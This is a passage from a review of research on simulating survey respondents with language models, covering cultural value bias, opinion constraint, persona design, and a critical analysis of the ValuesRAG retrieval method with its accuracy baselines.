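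Reducing social bias and improving accuracy can also conflict. Lutz and colleagues treat it as a fault if a self-description reveals the persona's race or gender. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a simulation should reproduce people's prejudices when researchers are studying those prejudices. If English people hold mistaken views about the French, an accurate simulation of English people should reproduce those views.

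### Life stories with the person's own words supplied

Missing information cannot explain everything that models leave out. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 154 interviews in which Black and White Americans described their lives as the chapters of a book, speaking about 3,000 words each. None of the interviews were in the models' training data. The models were asked to summarise each interview in five to seven sentences, focusing on how the person found meaning in life, and to list the person's core values.

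One man described early success at school, followed by an addiction connected to his family. A summary left out the success and presented his entire life as revolving around addiction. Another summary turned a Black interviewee's account of growing up with few positive experiences of White people into "hatred for white people". Three psychology students who knew the material read eight interviews in full and found that the summaries often omitted or played down painful events. One person's summaries left out the death of a brother, and another's left out childhood sexual abuse.

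A summary this short has to leave out most of what a person says, so an omission is not necessarily a bias. The researchers found stronger evidence of bias when they added one sentence stating the person's race and gender and kept the interview the same. All three models then listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. The students also found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's lives, though with so few interviews this could be chance.

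In the study by Subbiah and colleagues, the values that models listed most often were resilience, family and personal growth, and their summaries tended to make events sound more positive than the speakers had. The researchers did not measure whether the summaries were more alike than the interviews, but people's lives look more similar when details of how they failed or what they lost are left out. Collecting better evidence about people does not prevent this if a model summarizes the evidence first, so the problem also matters for retrieval systems that store summaries instead of people's own answers. The researchers had to use small models because the interviews were confidential, and larger ones may do better.

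### Uses that survive the criticism

Anthis and colleagues offer the best defence of simulation. They accept that models' answers lack diversity and misrepresent groups, but consider these problems solvable and note that most studies have tried only a few of the available methods. A one-line identity label is among the weakest of these methods. They recommend giving the model richer material, such as long interviews or a person's own messages, and fine-tuning it on human data. They also suggest asking the model to act as an expert predicting people's answers instead of playing a role.

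They also point to a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjusting for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and actual average effects was 91% for GPT-4 and 84% for ordinary people. However, a model can predict an average effect without knowing how much people vary, because the effect is a difference between two averages. GPT-4's predictions were also substantially less accurate for particular groups than for the whole population.

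For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where mistakes do less harm because people will take part later. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also accept simulations in pilot studies, as a supplement to human participants. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position and recommends that researchers limit their claims, because simulated people vary too little and marginalised groups may disappear from the results.

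The defence holds best when nobody treats the simulated answer as a finding about people. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) studies one such use, in which a researcher rehearses an interview with a simulated participant and can notice that a question is confusing or invites a one-word reply. The defence holds less well for exploration, which is meant to uncover possibilities the researcher had not considered. Someone preparing a study of non-binary people would get answers from GPT-4 about ignored pronouns, which they probably expected, but might get none that describe using two sets of pronouns.

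Developers can also use simulated people to test software that conducts interviews. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a language model judged how coherent such interviews were and which topics they covered, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of experts in qualitative research. Human participants reported how comfortable they had felt, while the language model estimated the simulated participants' comfort from the transcript. The researchers did not check those estimates against anyone else's judgment.

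## Personality and belief systems: variation between individuals

People of the same age, race and party can still differ in how they think, what they value and how they combine opinions. Researchers measure this variation with psychological tests, value surveys and the correlations between people's opinions. They have applied all three to language models, beginning with how a model answers when the prompt doesn't describe a particular person.

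### The psychology of a model without a persona

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, objected to the common claim that language models respond like "humans", because human psychology differs so much between societies. They collected 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each question from the World Values Survey and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 variables, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

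For each nation, the team also correlated people's average answers with GPT's. This similarity fell as a nation's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with a distance score. It rose with national income and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, with a correlation of 0.85 for each.

A test of thinking style gave a similar result. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. Westerners tend to pair things in the same category (hair and beard), while people in many other societies tend to pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", GPT mostly listed personal characteristics, as Westerners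 do, rather than family ties and social roles.

These comparisons use averages, so we can't tell from them whether GPT's 1,000 answers varied as much as the answers of a country's people. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), when models answered as a "typical person", their answers resembled those of Catholic European countries and varied much less than people's. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's, but not far enough.

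The lean toward Western values has persisted. Atari told IT Brief Australia (*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, 2026) that the results were largely unchanged with newer models and when the questions were translated into Spanish. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared Claude's, GPT-5.4's and Gemini's responses to personal dilemmas with the values that people in ten countries report. The models were too individualistic on average, and the gap for Nigeria was more than twice the average. For Japan, they were not individualistic enough, which the researchers attribute to traditional stereotypes of the country.

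A model's exact position among the world's cultures is much less certain. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tried to place twelve models, including five aimed at East Asian or Arabic users, on a well-known map that arranges countries by their answers to ten questions. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half. But changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between actual countries. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini were about 3 units apart.

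For 42% of the combinations of model and question, the noise from rewording and random sampling exceeded the spread between models. This makes it hard to say which of two models is more Western, but it casts little doubt on their shared Western lean, because models that all lean the same way will differ little from one another.

### Whether richer descriptions help

Most people are unlike their country's average, so developers have tried to make simulated respondents more individual by describing them in more detail. Some collections of personas now give each one hundreds of attributes. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested the assumptions behind this practice. Despite the title, they studied persona prompts and not personality questionnaires. They identified four assumptions:

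- A richer description gives a more faithful simulation.
- Adding another attribute makes the simulation more accurate.
- Any two sets of attributes of the same size are equally easy to simulate.
- A persona that works for one task works for others.

In one study, researchers began with personas that stated only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. Each persona answered a fixed set of questions about matters of taste and attitude. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over the answers and measured how far apart the personas were. Adding detail brought the personas closer together. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9, or by 59%. It fell by about 35% in the base version, so post-training seems to strengthen the effect. Stretching the same attributes into a story of over 2,000 tokens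 did not steadily reduce the distances, so prompt length does not explain the result.

However, distances between activations don't measure differences between answers, and each attribute may have less influence when the prompt contains more of them. The team therefore also used human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites to pick pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, each defined by up to four traits. They then checked whether the simulated versions of those groups disagreed too. The highest correlation between human and simulated disagreement was 0.30, for a small base model on OpinionQA. For GPT-4o on websites, the correlation was −0.37.

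The low correlation Bhattacharyya and colleagues report is good evidence that models incorrectly predict which groups disagree most, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that models make different groups alike. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it would be just as low if the models exaggerated the wrong ones. Choosing only pairs that disagree strongly also tends to lower the correlation, and in small groups some of those disagreements will be due to chance.

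In the most practical test, simulated audiences predicted whether tweets by technology, airline and fashion brands would attract high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and gender were right 61.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for detailed profiles of the brand's ideal customer written by a model and 50.7% for those written by experts. For marketing emails, the figures were 70.0% with age and gender and 58.6% with the detailed profiles. The simpler personas may have done better partly because a set of ideal customers leaves out everyone else who sees a tweet. The test scored the combined prediction of all the personas, so it doesn't show whether any of them resembled a real person.

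Which attributes to include depends on the task. Education worked well for political opinions and gender for moral dilemmas, while political identity and income often reduced accuracy when combined with other attributes. This is surprising because Bisbee et al. found that removing the political facts greatly increased the error for parties and ideological groups. The researchers found the good combinations by searching through many, so these results need confirmation on new data.

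### What remains after removing the average

Guessing the same answer to a question for every person can correlate well with people's answers across many questions, because some statements are more popular than others. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes this advantage by subtracting each question's human average from both the human and the simulated answers. When GPT-4.1 answered 133 questions using full personas, its average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. After the subtraction, its answers explained only 4.4% of the variance in how individuals differed from the average, a correlation of about 0.2.

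In another dataset, Twin-2K-500, the researchers separated two kinds of individual variation: a person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions, and their departures from that tendency on particular questions. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the departures. A single scale cannot capture these departures, such as when a person distrusts most institutions but admires the army.

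The model did best where people stated their own support for policies. On those ten questions, it recovered 13.4% of the variance around the averages, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions outside the policy task. People's answers varied around the averages by about the same amount in both sets. The personas may have contained little relevant information about the other subjects, or the model may have failed to use it. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and only the first would be a reason to collect more evidence about each person, for example through interviews.

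### How one opinion predicts another

Someone who knows a person's view on gun laws can usually guess their view on abortion a little better than chance. Political scientists call this dependence between opinions "constraint". In 1964, Philip Converse argued that constraint is weak in the general public and strongest among people who follow politics closely. A realistic simulation should therefore contain many people whose opinions do not all fit one ideology.

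Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested this with 28 models and 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. Their main measure comes from principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted combination of questions that captures the most variation in answers, and in political surveys it often resembles a left-right scale. The larger its share of the variance, the more a single scale describes everyone's opinions.

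A simple case shows how the measure works. If every pair among k questions has the same positive correlation r, the share of the first component is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With three unrelated questions, the share is 1/3, or 33%, because each question varies independently. It rises to 47% with correlations of 0.2 and to 87% with correlations of 0.8. Small correlations matter more when there are many questions. For 52 questions, raising all correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the share from 12% to 31%.

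Barrie and Cerina calculated a second measure from the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no answers are correlated and approaches 0 when some answers determine others. By this measure, the simulated respondents had substantially higher constraint than people. The models overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and lacked the weaker ones. A weaker dimension might distinguish people who favour both generous welfare and traditional morality from people who reject both.

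Demographic traits also explained far more of the constraint in the models than in people. When Barrie and Cerina adjusted for the traits in the persona, correlations between opinions fell much more in the simulated data than in the human data. Real people's opinions remain connected for reasons other than their age, race or education.

Suchecki and Florès found the same problem outside the United States. They counted the effective number of independent dimensions in the answers to 15 European questions, which would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if one answer determined the rest. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. If the count was based on correlations, these numbers imply that the typical correlation between answers to two questions was 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models.

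The researchers also examined which persona attributes most influenced the answers. Personal values, such as the importance of tradition, accounted for about a third of what the persona could predict in people's answers, over half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. When the researchers left out the most influential attribute, the next one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions. When they left out the top three, about half of the variation between personas disappeared. The models behaved as if they were applying a simple rule to a few attributes, so the opinions in a simulated population will be more consistent with one another than those of real people.

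### Party in place of the person

In American surveys, party affiliation is usually the persona detail that most influences a model's answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* measured its effect in three surveys on subjects such as climate, taxes, abortion and public spending, using personas that stated age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table gives each statistic as a multiple of its human value, with a range for models that answered all three surveys.

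| | Qwen3.8 (27B) | Gemma 4 (26B) | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |

The top two rows are closely related. If party is the only link between two opinions, their correlation is 0.05 when party explains 5% of the variance in each, and 0.30 when it explains 30%. A model that relies too heavily on party therefore links opinions on issues that have little to do with each other, such as climate policy and health care for veterans.

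Qwen and Gemma answered every question separately, so the excess correlations must have come from the persona. GPT-6.1 Sol answered a whole questionnaire at once, which may have made its answers more consistent and inflated its lead in the table. Still, using a newer and more capable model clearly did not solve the problem.

The usual remedies are to raise the temperature, tell the model to avoid party stereotypes, or give each simulated person an invented life story. All of them reduced the correlations, but largely by making the answers more random. If half of the variance in each answer is random noise, the correlation between two answers falls by half, even if the underlying opinions are unchanged. The simulated population then looks less ideological, but its members no longer answer consistently.

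To test whether answers were stable, the researchers asked the same questions twice. In one of the surveys, people answered again after ten days, and 8.1% of their answers crossed the scale's midpoint. With the usual remedies, 14.9% to 18.1% of Qwen's answers crossed it. A company that used such a simulation to track opinion over time would report changes that had not happened.

### Personas with views of their own

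The proposed solution gives every persona lasting reasons to differ from its party. The program first draws a level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. It also draws how important six values are to the persona, including tradition, security and achievement. Finally, it selects the issues on which the persona is more liberal or more conservative than others with the same general politics. Highly engaged personas have no such deviations and the least engaged have many, in line with Converse's account.

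One example is a man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat but rarely follows politics. In the prompt, he is somewhat more conservative on climate than people with similar politics, noticeably more liberal on regulating banks and noticeably more conservative on taxes. The program draws all of this at random rather than from a real person, so the method can restore disagreement without data on who disagrees.

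The program then sharpens the probabilities so that a persona gives nearly the same answer each time, which turns a 60/40 split between two options into about 94/6. These personas already differ from one another, whereas sharpening ordinary personas would push all Democrats towards the same answers. After sharpening, the program shifts the answers to match published results for the whole population and, in the main tests, for each party.

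The researchers compared the method with six other kinds of persona, adjusting each until its answers were 90% as stable as people's. They measured how far the correlations between simulated answers were from those between human answers. Two random samples of real people also differ a little, so the lowest expected error is above zero.

| Error in the correlations | Two human samples | New personas | Best alternative |
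|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on five policy areas, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Opinions on five policy areas, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Public spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Public spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new personas had the lowest error in every row. The best alternative had more error than the human samples, and the new personas removed between 18% and 66% of that excess. Adding hobbies and routines of similar length did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come from longer prompts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' warning about rich descriptions therefore does not apply to all detail. An attribute helps if it gives the persona a stable reason to answer differently on the subject being asked about.

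On Qwen, though, much of the gain hardly depended on the language model. Applying the random deviations directly to the answers of ordinary personas gave an error of 1.74 in the survey on five policy areas, close to the full method's 1.65. On Gemma the same shortcut gave an error of 2.46, so there the model contributed by turning the description into coherent answers.

GPT-6.1 Sol does not provide its answer probabilities, so sharpening is not possible. The new personas did better than the alternatives when the researchers matched only the results for the whole population, but not when they also matched those for each party. The method also requires someone to name every issue in advance, because a deviation on taxes does not carry over to a subject that the prompt leaves out. The simulated people were still too easy to influence. A news-style introduction changed real people's views on related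 spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Qwen personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new ones.

### Correct toplines without the right people

A simulation can match the overall results for every question without containing anyone like the people it represents. Suppose four real people and four simulated people answer four questions.

| | Tax the rich more | Expand welfare | Allow abortion | Legalise cannabis |
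|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real persons 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Real persons 3 and 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated persons 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated persons 3 and 4 | No | No | No | No |

All eight toplines are 50%, yet each simulated person agrees with each real person on only two of the four questions, the number expected from coin tosses. Coin tosses would even be better in one respect, because one in eight of the resulting people would match a real person on all four questions. The first principal component's share of the variance would not reveal the error either. Opinions go together in different ways in the two groups, but the share is 100% in both because any one answer determines the other three.

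Kumagae and Kaneko found that real simulations have this problem. They used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. Within groups that shared up to eight traits, they compared 100 people with 100 simulated respondents. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, rises above 1 when the simulation leaves some people without a close match. One of their reference programs draws each answer independently, using the share of people who gave each answer to that question. Another, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between answers to pairs of questions.

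| Respondent coverage gap | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models with corrected toplines | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The language models covered the real respondents less well than a program that draws each opinion independently. That program and the other reference, a copula that preserves correlations between opinions, had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were then compared with. Correcting the models' toplines removes part of that advantage, and the models then did better than the independent draws but still worse than the copula. Both this study and *Plausible but Not Valid* use a copula as a reference because a model that cannot beat it adds nothing to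 the correlations already known from human data.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 and two Google models produced respondents close to the typical person and missed the unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano and two open models produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. More capable models did somewhat better on the election survey, and all six models improved on both surveys when they saw all of a simulated person's earlier answers instead of at most three. Even with these improvements, no model's score fell below the copula's.

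Generating more respondents helps the language models only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the independent draws reached 1.00 on the World Values Survey, because that many random combinations include one close to almost everyone. The three language models tested at that size were still between 1.09 and 1.13. At their rate of improvement, they would have needed at least half a million simulated people per group to reach 1.00.

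## ValuesRAG: retrieving the survey answers of similar people

Survey answers from real people with similar lives could replace some of the guessing a language model does when it is given a persona prompt. In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025) tested this idea with a system that searches the records of 97,221 World Values Survey participants. For each simulated person, it finds three participants with similar demographics and adds descriptions of their values to the prompt.

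### From survey records to an answer

One of the people the team simulated was a 63-year-old white man who had taken the US General Social Survey. He belonged to the United Presbyterian Church, was married without children, had finished high school and had a household income of $90,000 to $109,000 a year. The question was whether sex before marriage is always wrong, almost always wrong, sometimes wrong or not wrong at all.

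Seo and colleagues prepared the collection beforehand from the World Values Survey, which asked 259 questions about values and 31 about demographics between 2017 and 2022. They set aside 52 of the values questions for a separate test. A language model summarised each participant's answers to the other 207, first by topic and then in a single paragraph, and wrote another paragraph about the participant's demographics. These paragraphs are short enough to fit in a prompt, but they may lose much of what a person said, as the summaries of life stories did.

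The model also turned the Presbyterian man's demographics into a paragraph. A program called E5 then converted all the demographic paragraphs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions for texts with similar meanings. The system compared the man's embedding, a, with each participant's, b, by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

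The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so only their directions matter. With two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The system kept the 100 participants most similar to the man.

A reranker then chose three of the 100. E5 processes each paragraph separately, so the system can calculate the participants' embeddings once and reuse them in every search. But an embedding may lose details such as the difference between a Presbyterian and a Baptist. A reranker processes two paragraphs together and scores how well they match, which is more precise but too slow to run on the whole collection.

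All three selected participants were white American men. One was 60, Protestant and divorced, with a degree, two children and a high income. His values included progressive politics, civil rights and "faith amid diverse beliefs". Another was 63, Protestant and married, with a high school diploma, two children and a semi-skilled job. He valued work, tolerance and political moderation. The published example includes little about the third man except his age, 65.

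The final prompt contained the Presbyterian's demographics, the three records and the question, with instructions to find the best demographic match, infer from that person's values how the Presbyterian would answer, and return the number of the chosen option. The married 63-year-old matches best, but the printed description of his values does not mention sex before marriage, so the model has to guess from his tolerance and moderation. Seo and colleagues call the resulting reasoning culturally plausible, but they print neither the model's answer nor the Presbyterian's own, so the example shows how the search works but not whether it helped.

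The search also doesn't use the question, so the Presbyterian gets the same three neighbours whether the question is about taxes or premarital sex. Yet income probably matters more for views on taxes, and church membership more for views on premarital sex.

### Six surveys and two models

Seo and colleagues tested ValuesRAG on six regional surveys with a total of 538 questions about values. They used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, and compared it with four simpler prompts. These gave the model no description of the person, the same demographic summary that ValuesRAG used, five randomly chosen example answers, or both the summary and the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-4o mini before the slash and Gemini after it.

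| | No description | Demographics | Examples | Demographics and examples | ValuesRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Values Study | 55.7 / 54.2 | 57.4 / 56.0 | 52.7 / 52.3 | 59.4 / 58.5 | 60.2 / 58.7 |
| General Social Survey (US) | 60.3 / 64.1 | 75.6 / 74.9 | 65.4 / 63.8 | 72.9 / 71.9 | 77.8 / 76.9 |
| Chinese General Social Survey | 40.2 / 45.0 | 48.1 / 47.7 | 46.3 / 45.6 | 50.5 / 50.3 | 53.9 / 53.4 |
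| Pew survey of India | 61.1 / 60.2 | 61.6 / 60.5 | 58.0 / 57.8 | 63.3 / 62.5 | 70.0 / 67.9 |
| AmericasBarometer (Latin America) | 42.0 / 41.5 | 47.4 / 47.5 | 42.2 / 41.9 | 44.1 / 44.5 | 50.3 / 47.1 |
| Afrobarometer | 39.2 / 41.8 | 55.6 / 52.6 | 42.6 / 47.6 | 53.1 / 51.7 | 59.5 / 54.7 |
| Average | 49.7 / 51.1 | 57.6 / 56.5 | 51.2 / 51.5 | 57.2 / 56.6 | 62.0 / 59.8 |

With GPT-4o mini, average accuracy was 57.6% using demographics alone and 62.0% with retrieval. The gain was largest in India, at 8.4 percentage points, and smallest in the United States, at 2.2. ValuesRAG significantly outperformed every alternative on all six surveys with GPT-4o mini and on four with Gemini. In Latin America, Gemini did slightly better with demographics alone than with ValuesRAG.

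With one retrieved summary, GPT-4o mini's average accuracy was 60.8%. Three summaries gave 62.0%, five gave 61.7% and ten gave 60.7%. On the American survey, accuracy with ten summaries was 73.8%, lower than with none. The team attributes the decline to less relevant records diluting the useful ones. It chose three summaries after seeing results from the same six surveys, which slightly inflates the system's reported accuracy. However, every number of summaries it tried gave a higher average than demographics alone.

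The comparison with example answers is less convincing, because Seo and colleagues used a weak version of that method. The method comes from *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025), which showed models five answers typical of a country before asking about another value. Examples worded like the new question worked better there than random ones. With similarly worded examples, Llama 3 8B moved closer to the American majority on 73% of the questions where it had not already agreed with that majority every time.

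In a separate test on the World Values Survey, the team replaced the neighbours' summaries with a summary of the simulated person's own values. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the held-out questions from 67.5% with demographics alone to 68.9%, and Gemini's from 65.1% to 65.8%. These gains were smaller than those from three neighbours' summaries on the regional surveys, although the questions differ, so the gains are not directly comparable. The result still suggests that the neighbours' summaries helped mainly by giving the model information about what people in a country or region tend to think.

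### The missing constant guess

Before scoring the answers, the team converted each one to "disagree" if it was at or below the midpoint of the scale and "agree" if it was above. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 6 is therefore treated the same as a 10 but as the opposite of a 5. For the Presbyterian, "sometimes wrong" and "not wrong at all" would count as the same answer. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide differences in people's values.

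In Latin America, ValuesRAG scored 50.3% with GPT-4o mini and 47.1% with Gemini. The questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50% on average. Always guessing the more common answer would score at least 50%, and far more when most people agree.

Seo and colleagues do not report this baseline, but their results put a lower limit on it. Without a description of the person, GPT-4o mini gave the correct answer in 39.2% of the African cases, so a program that always gave the opposite of the model's answer would have been right in the other 60.8%. That program could not adapt to the individual either, so giving everyone the more common answer must be right in at least 60.8% of cases. The table applies this reasoning to each survey, using whichever model gives the higher limit.

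| | Constant guess, at least | ValuesRAG with GPT-4o mini | ValuesRAG with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7% | 60.2% | 58.7% |
| United States | 64.1% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| China | 59.8% | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| India | 61.1% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| Latin America | 58.5% | 50.3% | 47.1% |
| Africa | 60.8% | 59.5% | 54.7% |
| Average | 60.0% | 62.0% | 59.8% |

ValuesRAG was below the limit on three of the six surveys with both models, and the true baseline may be higher than the limit. The calculation assumes that the prompt without a description was the same for everyone and that the team could score every reply. If unreadable replies counted as wrong, the limits for China, Latin America and Africa would be too high. The constant guess also has an advantage because it uses the real majority answers. Retrieval improved on a demographic prompt, but outside the United States, India and perhaps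 Europe, the experiment gives no evidence that it predicted people's answers better than always guessing the majority answer.

In Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), giving everyone the most common answer to each question correctly predicted 52.6% of 10,000 World Values Survey answers from 12 countries. GPT-4o scored 52.8%, although its prompts described each person's religion, trust in others and attitude to authority. Giving the most common answer in each country scored 63.2%, more than any of the 16 models tested, though those common answers were calculated from the same data used for scoring. Ordinary statistical predictors would be another useful comparison. In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), random forests trained on survey data were slightly more accurate than language models.

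### High accuracy without disagreement

A simulation can score higher on individual accuracy by exaggerating the majority, as the earlier example with two groups showed. If 70% of a country's people agree with a statement, a simulation that answers "agree" for everyone scores 0.70 with no diversity, while one that assigns "agree" to a random 70% of people scores 0.58.

Retrieval can produce either result, depending on how the system uses the records. For example, a system could retrieve random members of the right group and have each simulated person give those members' majority answer.

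| People retrieved | Simulated people who agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.61 |
| 11 | 92% | 0.67 |
| The whole group | 100% | 0.70 |

Copying one neighbour's answer preserves the disagreement. Each increase in the number of neighbours who vote makes the simulation more accurate but less like the population. ValuesRAG does not take votes, and its accuracy fell when it used ten records, so the simulation does not model how it works. But its average accuracy of 0.62 could come from distinguishing people well or from leaning towards the majority. Seo and colleagues did not measure the spread of the answers, so we cannot tell which from their results.

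Ziaei measured both the accuracy and the spread of models' answers. The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, that Ziaei had fine-tuned on other questions from the World Values Survey. It matched 57.9% of people's answers, but the standard deviation of its answers within a country was on average half the human one. The figure was 11% of the human one in Nigeria and 70 to 87% in the Western countries. The base model from which Tulu 3 was developed matched only 50.3% of answers, and its standard deviation was 22% above the human one. Yet its overall distribution of answers was slightly closer to people's (a Wasserstein distance of 0.52, compared with 0.55 for the fine-tuned model).

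In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) show that a model can score higher by moving towards the majority. They fine-tuned six open models on answers from the same survey, then compared the models' answers with those of people in 14 countries, giving partial credit for answers close to the right one on a scale. Fine-tuning raised all six models' scores, by up to 11.9 points, but made personas from different countries more alike. The average difference between countries is 37.9 for people. For the models, it fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11, and one version of Gemma 2 ended at 0.5.

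For example, when asked how often they attend religious services, people spread their answers over seven options, the most popular of which attracted 39%, while the fine-tuned models mostly gave that one answer. Across all the questions, people chose the most popular option about half the time, and the fine-tuned models chose it more often. Neither Ziaei nor Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval, which might affect diversity differently. But their results show that models can become more accurate on values surveys while losing much of the disagreement among their answers.

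### Two people with the same demographics

ValuesRAG cannot distinguish two people with the same demographic summary. Another 63-year-old Presbyterian with the same education, income and marital status might consider premarital sex always wrong, while the first man sees nothing wrong with it. The search would return the same three neighbours for both men and the model would receive the same prompt, so their simulated answers could differ only because the model samples its words at random. This sampling may reproduce the group's disagreement, but it cannot show which man holds which view.

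The same point has a simple mathematical form. Let Y be a person's answer, X the demographic profile and R(X) the records the search returns. Because the profile determines the records,

P(Y | X, R(X)) = P(Y | X).

Once we know the profile, the records contain no further information about this particular person. They can still be useful, because a language model's own estimate of P(Y | X) may be badly wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks that most older Presbyterians condemn premarital sex would learn something from reading about real ones. Retrieving records of demographically similar people can correct that kind of error about a group, which probably explains much of the gain in India.

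Three records are a small sample for this purpose. If 70% of a group agree with a statement, three random members will all agree 34% of the time (0.7³), so about a third of searches would return no disagreement. Instructing the model to rely on the best match reduces the sample further. In the Presbyterian's case, this means following the moderate 63-year-old rather than considering how he and the progressive 60-year-old might differ.

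Choosing neighbours by their answers instead of their demographics can distinguish people within the same demographic group. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tried this with the World Values Survey. For each of 800 participants, they used up to 200 answers to predict the person's answers to other questions. Their simplest methods, which used no language model, searched about 92,000 other participants for those who shared the most answers with the person and copied those participants' answers. The table gives accuracy for the survey's full range of answers and for a coarser version that merges answers such as "very secure" and "quite secure".

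| | Merged answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Copy of the most similar participant | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| Most common answer among the most similar participants | 73.7% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o did worse than the constant guess even with 200 of the person's own answers. When given demographics, it scored 4.6 percentage points below the constant guess on answers merged into two sides, and 8 points below on the full range. Merging answers, as Seo and colleagues did, may therefore make a language model look more competitive than it is. Participants who gave similar answers predicted a person's answers much better than the worldwide majority did. The survey records therefore contain information about how individuals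 differ, but GPT-4o largely failed to use it.

A language model can learn to use this information. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers of 1,600 people per question, and it reached 74.7% on merged answers and 60.6% on the full range. That slightly exceeds the best search, which drew on far more people. But all of these methods require dozens or hundreds of answers from a person before they can find others who think alike, whereas ValuesRAG needs only a demographic profile.

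### Later systems that compare distributions

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ValuesRAG's main assumption, that people's answers to one survey help predict how similar people answer another. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from real survey participants' answers and assigned 30 personas to each demographic group, such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49. Each persona estimated the distribution of answers to a question, and the researchers compared the average of these estimates with the group's real distribution. The baseline prompt stated only the group's defining trait.

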